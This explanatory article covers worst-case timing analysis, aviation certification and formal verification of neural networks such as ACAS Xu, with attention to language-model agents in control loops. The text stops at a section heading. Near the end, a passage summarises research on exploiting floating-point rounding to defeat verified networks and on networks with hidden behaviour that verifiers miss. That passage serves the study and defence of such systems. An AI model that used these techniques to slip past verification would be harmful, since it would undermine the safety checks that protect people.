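# Bounding the worst-case behaviour of AI agents in safety-critical control loops

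## Control loops, deadlines and the two ways an AI agent can fail

Aircraft, cars, chemical plants and industrial robots rely on software that must act on the physical world at the right moment. Engineers call such a system safety-critical when a fault in it could injure or kill people. Before it enters service, they have to show that it behaves acceptably in the worst case as well as on average. For conventional software, they can compute a limit on how long the program will run, or estimate one from measurements where computing it is too hard. Some teams choose or build hardware that makes the limit easy to find.

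In the past few years, researchers have started to put large language models into these systems, along with related models that turn camera images into robot movements. A trained model that maps observations to actions is called a learned policy. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line, and a language model can output almost any text. The older methods may not apply to these models.

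### A loop with a period and a deadline

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a system senses a physical process, decides what to do and acts on it. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a typical one, in which an outside computer controls the company's robot arm. In each one-millisecond period, the computer receives measurements of the joints, such as their position and velocity, and can send back commands, such as the torque each joint should apply. Franka Robotics warns that in a loop this fast, everything between reading the measurements and writing the command must finish within a deadline of 500 microseconds, and that a poor network card or an operating system without a real-time kernel can use up some of that time.

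Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure. An emergency stop in front of an obstacle has a hard deadline. Occasionally missing a soft deadline only lowers quality, as when a video call drops a frame.

As *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains, a digital control loop can tolerate some missed deadlines, and how many depends on the machine, the control law and the sampling period. If misses happen too often, or too many happen in a row, the loop may become unstable and the machine uncontrollable. Accepting a few misses can even improve control, because the designer can then run the loop faster than the worst case would allow. Engineers still like to state the requirement as a hard deadline, partly because they can then use simple general rules to check whether a set of tasks will fit on a processor.

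### The longest time a program can take

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest time it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting states. The input determines which branches the program takes and how many times its loops run. The processor's state also matters because recently used data is kept in a small, fast memory called the cache, and an instruction whose data is there finishes far sooner than one that has to wait for main memory. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a 2008 survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, puts the variation in a single instruction's execution time at several orders of magnitude.

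They also complain that the literature confuses the true worst case with estimates of it. The quantities stand in this relation:

longest observed time ≤ true WCET ≤ safe upper bound

Suppose the slowest of ten thousand test runs of a braking routine takes 310 microseconds, the true WCET, which nobody knows, is 390, and an analysis of the code gives an upper bound of 450. If the deadline is 500, the bound proves that the routine will always finish in time. If the deadline is 420, the routine will still always finish in time, but the bound cannot prove it, so the engineers must make the analysis more precise or buy a faster processor. If the deadline is 350, the routine may one day be late, even though every test run finished at least 40 microseconds early.

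Tests generally underestimate the worst-case execution time (WCET) because they cover only some of the possible runs. Wilhelm and colleagues nevertheless found that measurement was the common method in most of industry. To support a guarantee, a bound must be at least as high as the WCET. It should also be tight, because a bound of ten seconds on the braking routine would be correct but too loose to be useful.

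No method can produce such a bound for every program, because it would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real-time programmers therefore restrict their programs so that every loop has a known maximum number of iterations and any recursion has a fixed maximum depth. Static analysis then derives a bound from the program and a model of the hardware, without running the program. Measurement-based analysis uses observed runs and can offer only an estimate. One variant produces a probabilistic WCET (pWCET), a distribution meant to give, for each time budget, an upper bound on the probability that a run exceeds it.

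### One in a billion hours

In certification, a manufacturer presents an argument and supporting evidence to an authority that can reject it. For large aircraft in the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The core of the argument is a system safety assessment. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the FAA's rules, defines this as a structured process for identifying the risks in an aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements.

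The assessment grades failures by their consequences. A minor failure might slightly raise the crew's workload. A catastrophic one kills more than one person, usually with the loss of the airplane, and the rules require it to be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type, and that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

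An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how to comply, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget for all such hazards together of

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

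Checking every hazard against a shared total turned out to be onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and comes from dividing a rough estimate by a round number. The FAA defends it on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but does not treat meeting it as sufficient. A design that meets the figure in calculation still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and as a rule no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

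A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion flight hours, so nobody demonstrates the required failure rate by flying. For hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the redundancy between them. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a process of setting requirements, validating them and verifying the design against them. The process is more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe. It also depends on requirements that engineers can write down and check for completeness, which is already difficult for a learned policy.

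### How a language model arrives at an action

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Token *i*, with score zᵢ, receives

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

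where T, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when the draw yields a special end marker, or when the answer reaches an output cap, a fixed limit on the number of tokens.

Identical prompts to a language model can yield different outputs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats this as one of the main differences from a conventional supervisory controller. The running time depends on how many tokens the model produces before the end marker, and nobody knows that number beforehand. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of exactly 100 tokens, the output space, meaning the set of all outputs the model can produce, has 10⁵⁰⁰ members.

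An agent wraps a second loop around this one. The model's text may contain a request for a tool, such as a sensor reading, a calculation or a movement command. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Among the systems in the survey are software bridges that open a drone's flight functions to a language model. An agent with such access, on an order to inspect a roof, might ask for the battery level, take off, request a camera image and choose each step in the light of the last result. If it needs K rounds, the whole task takes roughly

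Σₖ (nₖ · t + sₖ), for k from 1 to K,

where nₖ is the number of tokens in round k, t the time per token and sₖ the time the tool takes. In a conventional real-time program engineers fix the counterparts of K and nₖ in advance. In an agent the model's own output determines them, unless the designer imposes caps. An early mistake also stays in the text and can mislead every later round.

### Where the model sits

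Du and Chan sort published systems by how tightly the model is coupled to the fast loop, and conclude that guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. They have no separate category for a model that only advises a person, which is the loosest arrangement and probably the easiest to introduce. Adding it gives four possible placements for the model.

| Placement | What the model produces | Example | Guarantee that survives |
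|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a person | A diagnosis or recommendation | Explaining a machine fault to an operator | The controller keeps its own guarantees; the person's response has no calculated error rate |
| Tuner of a conventional controller's parameters | Targets, limits or gains, every few seconds or minutes | LanguageMPC, which adjusts the settings of a driving controller | Stability of the inner loop, if a filter checks each new setting |
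| Planner | A sequence of steps or skills | SayCan, which breaks a verbal request into skills a robot has | Checks on each step at run time; little where the planner acts unchecked |
| Direct controller | The movement commands themselves | RT-2, which turns images and instructions into robot actions | Essentially no formal guarantee |

The systems with the strongest guarantees keep the model out of the control loop. LLM4PLC, for instance, uses a language model to write code for industrial controllers, and classical verification checks the code before it runs in a plant.

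When an AI agent only gives advice, safety depends on the person it advises. The FAA does not consider it currently feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, and instead asks whether the crew will recognise a warning and can take the necessary action in time. Confident but wrong advice from a model would make it harder for the crew to do either.

A mathematical argument supports using the model as a tuner. Du and Chan write the setting that the model returns as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. Many controllers are input-to-state stable, so a bounded disturbance can push the machine only a bounded distance off course. If δ is also bounded, at least with a known probability, the combined system has a similar guarantee, which scales with the bound on δ. Du and Chan explicitly offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and it lacks a bound on δ.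 Engineers cannot infer the model's error rate from its token probabilities, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. In practice, the filter protects such a system, since it can reject any setting outside a range that engineers have already examined. But switching between settings that are each stable can still destabilise a machine, and hardly anyone has analysed the switches a language model would trigger.

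SayCan is included in the table because a second component screens out skills that the robot cannot carry out in its present situation. That component is itself a learned model and judges feasibility rather than safety, so it provides only limited assurance.

RT-2 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a type that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. VLA models respond within a fraction of a second. General language models are slower, and if one took two seconds to reply, the Franka arm's loop would run 2,000 cycles in that time. Direct control by general language models has mostly been of slow processes, such as greenhouse climate, which researchers have tried to control with several versions of GPT-4o. Du and Chan think the model sits above the fast loop because of what engineers can currently prove, and they expect pressure to move it closer to the actuators.

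### Too late, or wrong

A driving agent fails if it brakes for a pedestrian one second late, and also if it responds on time but accelerates. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) calls the first a timing failure, where the result arrives too early or too late, and the second a content failure, where the result itself is wrong.

The two failures interact because an agent chooses its action from observations that are already old when the action arrives. A car at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres during a two-second delay, and a steering command that suited the road at the start may not suit it at the end. The remedies are still different. When a tuner misses its deadline, the controller can keep the previous settings. A timer can cut off a model that generates output for too long, but it doesn't make a half-finished answer safe. That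 requires a check on the content, such as a safety gate that either passes on each proposed action or hands control to a simple, verified fallback controller.

A more fundamental difference is that time has a natural order and actions do not. Any two runs can be compared by how long they took, so the worst run can be defined without considering harm, and the deadline is a single point on the scale. Opening a valve can relieve a dangerous pressure in one state of the plant and flood a room with gas in another, so it is not inherently better or worse than closing it.

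Actions can be ranked from best to worst only after someone specifies what counts as harm. Control engineers often do this with a function h of the system's state, chosen so that h is zero or more wherever the system is safe. For a robot arm near a worker, h might be the distance between them minus half a metre. The worst action is then the one that leads to the lowest h, and a bound on it is meaningful. But the bound covers only what h measures, and this h ignores the arm's speed and whether it is holding a knife.

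The difficulty predates learned policies. Avizienis et al. observe that a system can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences. They add that it can take judgment to decide whether a failure occurred. The problem is manageable for conventional controllers because they do few things. Whoever writes the specification for an agent that can write any text and call any tool available to it has to foresee far more.

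There are two quantities to bound for an AI agent in a control loop, the time it takes to answer and the harm its answer can do. Engineers of flight software can compute a bound, estimate one from a sample of runs, or choose hardware that makes one easy to find. Which of these methods still work for a learned policy in the loop, and for which of the two quantities?

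## How Airbus flight software gets a computed time bound

Since the A380 airliner, Airbus has computed bounds on the worst-case execution time (WCET) of its flight-control software instead of relying on measurement. *WCET Computation of Safety-Critical Avionics Programs* (Souyris, 2010) attributes the change to more complex processors. Airbus computes the bounds with a static-analysis tool called aiT. According to AbsInt, the German firm that sells aiT and designed it with Airbus France, the Toulouse plant has used the tool for twenty years.

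### Why adding up measurements stopped working

Airbus's earlier method relied on how the software is built. A generator turns engineers' diagrams into code made almost entirely of copies of small standard pieces, such as a logical AND, an addition or a digital filter. Engineers measured how long each piece took under the worst starting conditions they could arrange, then added up the times of all the pieces in the program. On older processors, an instruction took the same time regardless of what had run before it, so the total was a safe bound that wasn't much too high.

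The method stopped working on the PowerPC MPC755, a faster processor with caches. Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues give two reasons in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*. The time of an instruction now depended on what the processor had done before, so engineers could hardly find the worst starting conditions for a piece, or be sure that the sum of the pieces' times was safe. Even a safe sum would have been far too high, because engineers would have had to assume that every piece started from a bad state.

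Suppose a filter takes 400 cycles when the processor must fetch its instructions from main memory, and 100 when they are already in the cache. If a task runs the filter ten times in a row, the old method gives 10 × 400 = 4,000 cycles, but the actual time is 400 + 9 × 100 = 1,300. An analysis can justify the lower figure only if it tracks the contents of the cache from one piece of code to the next.

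### From machine code to block times

aiT works on the executable file, the same machine code that flies. A compiler may rearrange loops and branches, and only the finished file fixes the addresses of instructions and data, which determine what the cache holds.

The tool first reconstructs the program's control-flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a sequence of instructions that always runs from start to finish, and each arrow is a possible step from one block to the next. The graph may include paths that the program never takes, but if it left out a real one, the bound could be too low. Some programs compute jump targets as they run. Thesing, one of the tool's developers, explains in the doctoral thesis *Safe and Precise WCET Determination by Abstract Interpretation of Pipeline Models* (2004) that if aiT cannot work out the possible targets, it stops with an error and an engineer has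 to list them.

The next step, value analysis, finds the numbers that each processor register may hold at each point in the program. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact states of a program with simpler descriptions that cover all of them, in this case ranges. Suppose a register holds a number from 0 to 9. After an instruction adds 1, the range is 1 to 10. If another branch sets the register to 20 and the two branches then meet, the analysis continues with the range 1 to 20. This range is less precise, since it includes numbers such as 15 that can never occur, but it is still safe because it covers every possible value.

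aiT uses the ranges to work out which memory addresses an instruction may access, which branches the program never takes and, for many loops, how often they can repeat. Thesing reports that in twelve tasks of avionics code, aiT found the exact address for 90 to 94 percent of reads from memory and showed that 7 to 14 percent of the instructions could never run.

Cache analysis applies the same technique to memory. For each point in the program, it keeps a list of the items that are certain to be in the cache. Where two branches meet, it keeps only the items on both lists. An access to a listed item is a guaranteed hit, and any other access may be a miss.

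Pipeline analysis then simulates each block, cycle by cycle, on a model of the processor. The pipeline is the part of a processor that works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Where an access could be a hit or a miss, the analysis follows both possibilities and merges them if they lead to identical states. The longest simulated run gives the time bound for the block.

A block in a loop may need more than one bound. The first pass usually loads the loop's instructions into the cache, so later passes run faster. Thesing gives the example of a 100-pass loop in which one pass takes the full time *e* and each of the others takes half as long. The true total is 50.5*e*, but an analysis that assumes the full time for every pass gives 100*e*. aiT can avoid most of this error by analysing the first pass separately.

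### The longest path as a linear program

Once every block has a time, aiT has to find the slowest path through the program. It cannot try every path, because a loop with a two-way branch and 20 iterations has 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. aiT therefore works with the number of times each block runs and ignores the order.

Take a program that needs 10 cycles of set-up and then enters a loop with at most 20 iterations. The loop test takes 5 cycles. Each iteration then follows either a fast branch of 12 cycles or a slow one of 30. If *x* stands for the number of times a block runs, the task is to maximise

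10·x(set-up) + 5·x(test) + 12·x(fast) + 30·x(slow)

under the constraints

x(set-up) = 1

x(test) = x(set-up) + x(fast) + x(slow)

x(fast) + x(slow) ≤ 20.

The program reaches the test once from the set-up and once after each iteration, which is why the second constraint holds. With 20 iterations the test runs 21 times, the last time to leave the loop. The maximum occurs when every iteration takes the slow branch:

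10 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 30 = 715 cycles.

Now suppose the slow branch handles an incoming message, and at most five messages can arrive. An engineer can add the constraint x(slow) ≤ 5. The other 15 iterations must take the fast branch, and the bound falls to

10 + 21 × 5 + 5 × 30 + 15 × 12 = 445 cycles.

One fact about the program has lowered the bound by 38 percent, to 445 cycles, with no change to the code or the processor. The new bound is valid only if that fact is true. If a sixth message can arrive, the program may take 463 cycles, 18 more than the bound.

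A problem with a linear formula to maximise, linear constraints and whole-number unknowns is an integer linear program. Large ones can take a very long time to solve. Other fields then accept a nearly optimal solution, but Wilhelm and colleagues point out that timing analysis cannot, because anything below the true maximum is an unsafe bound. Even so, most commercial tools, including aiT, rely on the technique, as Seidler, Michelis and colleagues note in *WASM-WCET*, a 2026 conference paper.

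### Where the loop bounds come from

The linear program takes the limit of 20 iterations as given. Because of the halting problem, no tool can find such a limit for every program, so programmers have to build the limits in.

A routine that repeats a calculation until the error is below 0.001 may have no limit that a tool can discover. If the programmer adds "or after 20 iterations", the routine has a limit for every input. An output cap similarly limits the loop in which a language model produces tokens. Recursion, in which a routine calls itself, also needs a maximum depth. Wilhelm and colleagues add that a bound easily loses its precision when the program allocates memory during the run or uses pointers whose targets the analysis cannot resolve.

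Even when a program follows these rules, a tool may lack information it needs. One of the two programs in the study by Souyris and colleagues looks up sines and cosines in a table, at a position it computes with floating-point numbers. aiT did not analyse floating-point arithmetic, so it could not narrow down the position in memory until engineers supplied the range in an annotation. The code generator had copied this kind of code throughout the program, and each copy needed its own annotation, so Airbus wrote a second generator to produce the annotations. Because a wrong annotation can make the bound too low, Airbus also planned to check the annotations when it validated the tool.

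The other program in the study is an interpreter. It reads a list of operations from a configuration table and runs the code for each one. Airbus had 256 such tables, for different tasks and different computers on the aircraft. The interpreter's code alone does not determine which operations will run or how many times, so engineers also had to give aiT the contents of the table. The interpreter therefore has a separate time bound for each table. Each analysis took 12 hours on average, though Airbus could run many in parallel.

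Seidler and colleagues met the same problem with WebAssembly, a portable program format spreading to industrial controllers. In the interpreter they studied, a single conditional branch instruction can involve 16 loops with no fixed limit on their iterations. They restricted which programs the device accepts and adapted their model of the interpreter to each program as the device loads it. The adaptation reduced overestimation by up to 98 percent.

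An AI agent that calls tools resembles an interpreter whose table the model writes as it goes, so engineers cannot analyse it in advance.

### The bounds Airbus obtained

*An abstract interpretation-based timing validation of hard real-time avionics software* (Langenbach, Heckmann and colleagues, 2004) describes aiT on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a simpler processor than the MPC755, and concludes that it gives more precise results than measurement-based methods with much less effort. Thesing's thesis contains the figures for twelve benchmark tasks, which Airbus staff chose and analysed themselves. Airbus's earlier method gave worst-case times of 5.97 to 6.29 milliseconds for these tasks, and aiT gave 5.19 to 5.61. No analysis took more than half an hour.

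The first program in the study by Souyris and colleagues runs on the MPC755 and has 24 tasks. A clock starts them one after another in a fixed order, and each must finish before the next tick. The interpreter also runs its tasks on a clock.

| Software | Processor | aiT's bound against measured times | aiT's bound against the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark tasks | ColdFire 5307 | Always higher; Wilhelm and colleagues put the overestimation at 15% | 6.2 to 13.5% lower |
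| Program of 24 tasks | MPC755 | Typically about 25% higher | Far lower; the old figures were useless |
| Interpreter with 256 tables | MPC755 | About 50% higher | Much lower, and within the time allowed |

The percentages in the third column overstate how loose the bounds are, because measured runs usually fall short of the true WCET. Souyris and colleagues attribute at least part of the interpreter's 50 percent figure to tests that did not get close enough to the worst case.

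Wilhelm and colleagues also compare the results with a 1995 study, which overestimated by 20 to 30 percent on a processor where a cache miss took 4 cycles. On the Airbus hardware, a miss took 60 cycles for an instruction and about 200 for data that had to cross the bus to other devices. Each access that the analysis cannot classify therefore adds far more to the bound, so a similar percentage of overestimation is considerable progress.

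Outsiders cannot check most of this. Airbus kept the absolute times for the MPC755 confidential, and the people who published the results worked for Airbus or on the aiT tool. Airbus's reliance on aiT is better evidence. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus has qualified the tool under DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, and uses its results to meet that standard's verification objectives. The most critical tasks run in a fixed order on a single processor, so the argument that they finish on time depends almost entirely on the computed bounds.

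Developers use measurement as well as static analysis to time software at the highest level of criticality. Airbus Defence & Space chose RapiTime for the computer that controls the refuelling boom of the A330 tanker, according to Rapita Systems, which makes the tool. RapiTime measures blocks of code on the real system and combines their times according to the program's structure. It needs no model of the processor, but its result is only an estimate.

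### When a faster step makes a slower run

Assuming a cache miss wherever the analysis cannot prove a hit is simpler but unsafe on many processors. They can have timing anomalies, in which a locally faster event, such as a cache hit, makes the whole run slower.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the ColdFire processor in which a cache hit can make a program run longer than a miss would. The processor fetches instructions from one side of a branch before it has evaluated the condition. After a hit, it has time to fetch from the wrong side, and those instructions push useful ones out of the cache. A miss delays the fetching until the condition is known, so the useful instructions stay in the cache. If a miss takes 25 cycles and the wrong fetch removes two items that the program soon needs, the hit saves 25 cycles but causes two later misses, which take 50.

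aiT therefore has to follow both the hit and the miss. Thesing compared this full analysis with a version that considers only the local worst case, using three small programs and the model of the PowerPC 755. For Dhrystone, a standard benchmark, the full analysis took 110 seconds instead of 3 and gave a bound of 22.2 million cycles instead of 20.2 million. Anomalies explain only part of the difference, since the full analysis also loses some precision when it combines the times of neighbouring blocks. But nobody can rely on the lower figure without first ruling anomalies out.

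Measurement has the same problem. Engineers may start a test with an empty cache because they believe it is the slowest case, but Thesing shows that this is not always true on the ColdFire.

### Hardware that outsiders cannot fully describe

A computed bound is only as reliable as the model of the hardware. Thesing built the models mainly from the manufacturer's handbooks, which left out necessary details and in places contradicted themselves. The ColdFire processor, for instance, has a cache with 128 sets of four places each, and it uses a counter to choose which item to remove when the cache is full. The handbook did not make clear whether one counter served all the sets or each set had its own.

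To find out whether the cache used a shared counter or separate ones, Thesing filled it, made 128 further accesses and then timed 128 reads of selected older items. If the counter was shared, 32 of these reads would miss; otherwise all of them would. A miss takes about 32 cycles and a hit 2, so the reads would take roughly 1,200 cycles with a shared counter and 4,100 with separate ones. This test and a second one with different addresses both pointed to a shared counter.

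Once the analysis loses track of a shared counter, it can never recover the counter's value, and it can then guarantee only that the most recently used item is in the cache. In practice, the bound is computed as if the cache were a quarter of its size.

For the MPC755, Motorola's designers answered many of the open questions. Most developers of timing tools cannot count on such help. Wilhelm and colleagues found that manufacturers generally do not disclose enough to validate a model. Developers can test a model by comparing its predictions with real runs, but these tests may miss an error.

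Multicore processors add another source of delay because their cores usually share memory. A read that takes 60 cycles when one core is working alone may have to wait while another core uses the memory. A braking task's running time then depends on unrelated programs running on other cores. A safe bound has to allow for the worst interference those programs could cause, and may be too loose to use unless the hardware or operating system limits that interference. The tools in the 2008 survey by Wilhelm and colleagues supported only single processors. Aviation authorities have since issued guidance on multicore systems, and some researchers design processors whose timing is easier to analyse.

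### What a computed bound requires

Before engineers try to compute a bound for another system, they can check four conditions:

1. They know the whole program in advance, including any table that it interprets. A trained network with fixed weights can meet this condition. An agent that chooses its tool calls as it runs does not.
2. Every loop has a maximum number of iterations, and any recursion has a maximum depth. One pass through an ordinary network of fixed size qualifies. Text generation qualifies only with an output cap.
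3. The hardware model is correct, and covers the memory and everything that competes for it as well as the processor. This was hard to achieve for the MPC755, which has a single core and whose designers were willing to help.
4. The property to bound is a single number, and the analysis can calculate it from the parts of the program. Execution time meets this condition because the times of the blocks add up along a path. A measure of harm, such as the distance between a robot arm and a worker, depends on how the arm and the worker move, so a model of the processor is not enough to bound it.

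## Proved bounds for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A small neural network has fixed weights and no open-ended loops, so static analysis can bound its running time. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University went further and proved statements about the outputs of a set of networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. This system tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

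### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment that all large airliners carry. Its designers scored each possible advisory for each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the table at more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concern about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

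The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values for the time, and there are five possible previous advisories, so they trained 9 × 5 = 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns a score for each of the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

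Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Each network has about 13,000 weights.

Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so the system could still give a faulty advisory at an untested input.

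### Splitting on the state of each unit

To verify a network, engineers specify a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then try to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output violates the condition. If the search rules out every input in the region, it proves that the condition holds there.

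When the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to linear formulas, and the search becomes a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A tiny network illustrates why it is often unnecessary to try all the combinations. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. Suppose the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Tracking ranges, as aiT does for processor registers, shows that each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This is a safe bound, but too loose. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases:

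- If it is on, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero, and the total is x, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, x is at most 0, and the total is −x, which is also at most 1.

One split has settled both units and proved the property.

Reluplex exploits this effect. It first lets a unit's output disagree with its sum, finds values that satisfy the linear formulas, and then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. As it runs, it tightens the ranges, which shows that many units have only one possible state. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

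### What Reluplex proved

One of the ten properties they tested concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The input region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second.

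The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which means the network always advises a turn. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for 42 of the 45 networks, in about 11 minutes each. They did not check the other three, which are for cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
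|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
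| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: advise clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples in the fourth row were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the researchers judged acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice contradicted the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

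Proving the head-on property provides little evidence that the network prevents collisions. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof establishes that the network gives sensible advice in this situation, but avoiding the collision depends on what the network advised much earlier.

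### From one advisory to a whole encounter

To prove that aircraft will not collide, engineers must combine the network with the equations of flight, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified open-source systems and verified that both were safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the same proof for the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds.

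They worked backwards from collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. For each rounded state from which a certain turn would lead to a collision one second later, they ran the network to check whether it would advise that turn. If it did, they went back another second. A chain that reaches back to the edge of the system's range, 60,760 feet, is a complete encounter that ends in a collision. If no chain gets that far, the system with rounding is safe.

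Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, usually in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also produced collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

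There is a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but it applies only to the system with rounding. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, aircraft using the original networks can collide.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations for comparison, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An engineer who ran only one such batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

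### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most verification tools assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A property can therefore hold for the network in exact arithmetic but fail for the program that runs it. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for its own calculations. It regularly measured and corrected the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

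Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used the gap to attack image classifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched for small changes that altered the answer through rounding errors, and found some. The errors differed between processors and software libraries, so each setup needed its own search.

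Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove a property of the ideal network, not of the deployed program. The program's output can depend on the order in which it adds numbers, and on parallel hardware that order may change from run to run. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

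These are deliberate attacks, and neither group broke a property of the ACAS Xu networks. Rounding matters most when a property holds by a tiny margin. Still, the failure resembles a wrong cache model in timing analysis, where the calculation is correct but describes a different machine from the one in use. Bak and Tran's approach is less exposed to this failure because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its formulas. If engineers run the same implementation that will fly, the check includes the rounding inside the network.

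Another option is to analyse the network's code with its rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11 percent of them and a wrong one for 3 percent. According to the paper, specialised verifiers, which ignore details such as rounding, can prove some properties of networks with more than a million units.

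Rounding has also complicated the annual competition between those specialised tools, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overrules a proof only if it violates the original property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software.

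### From five advisories to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings

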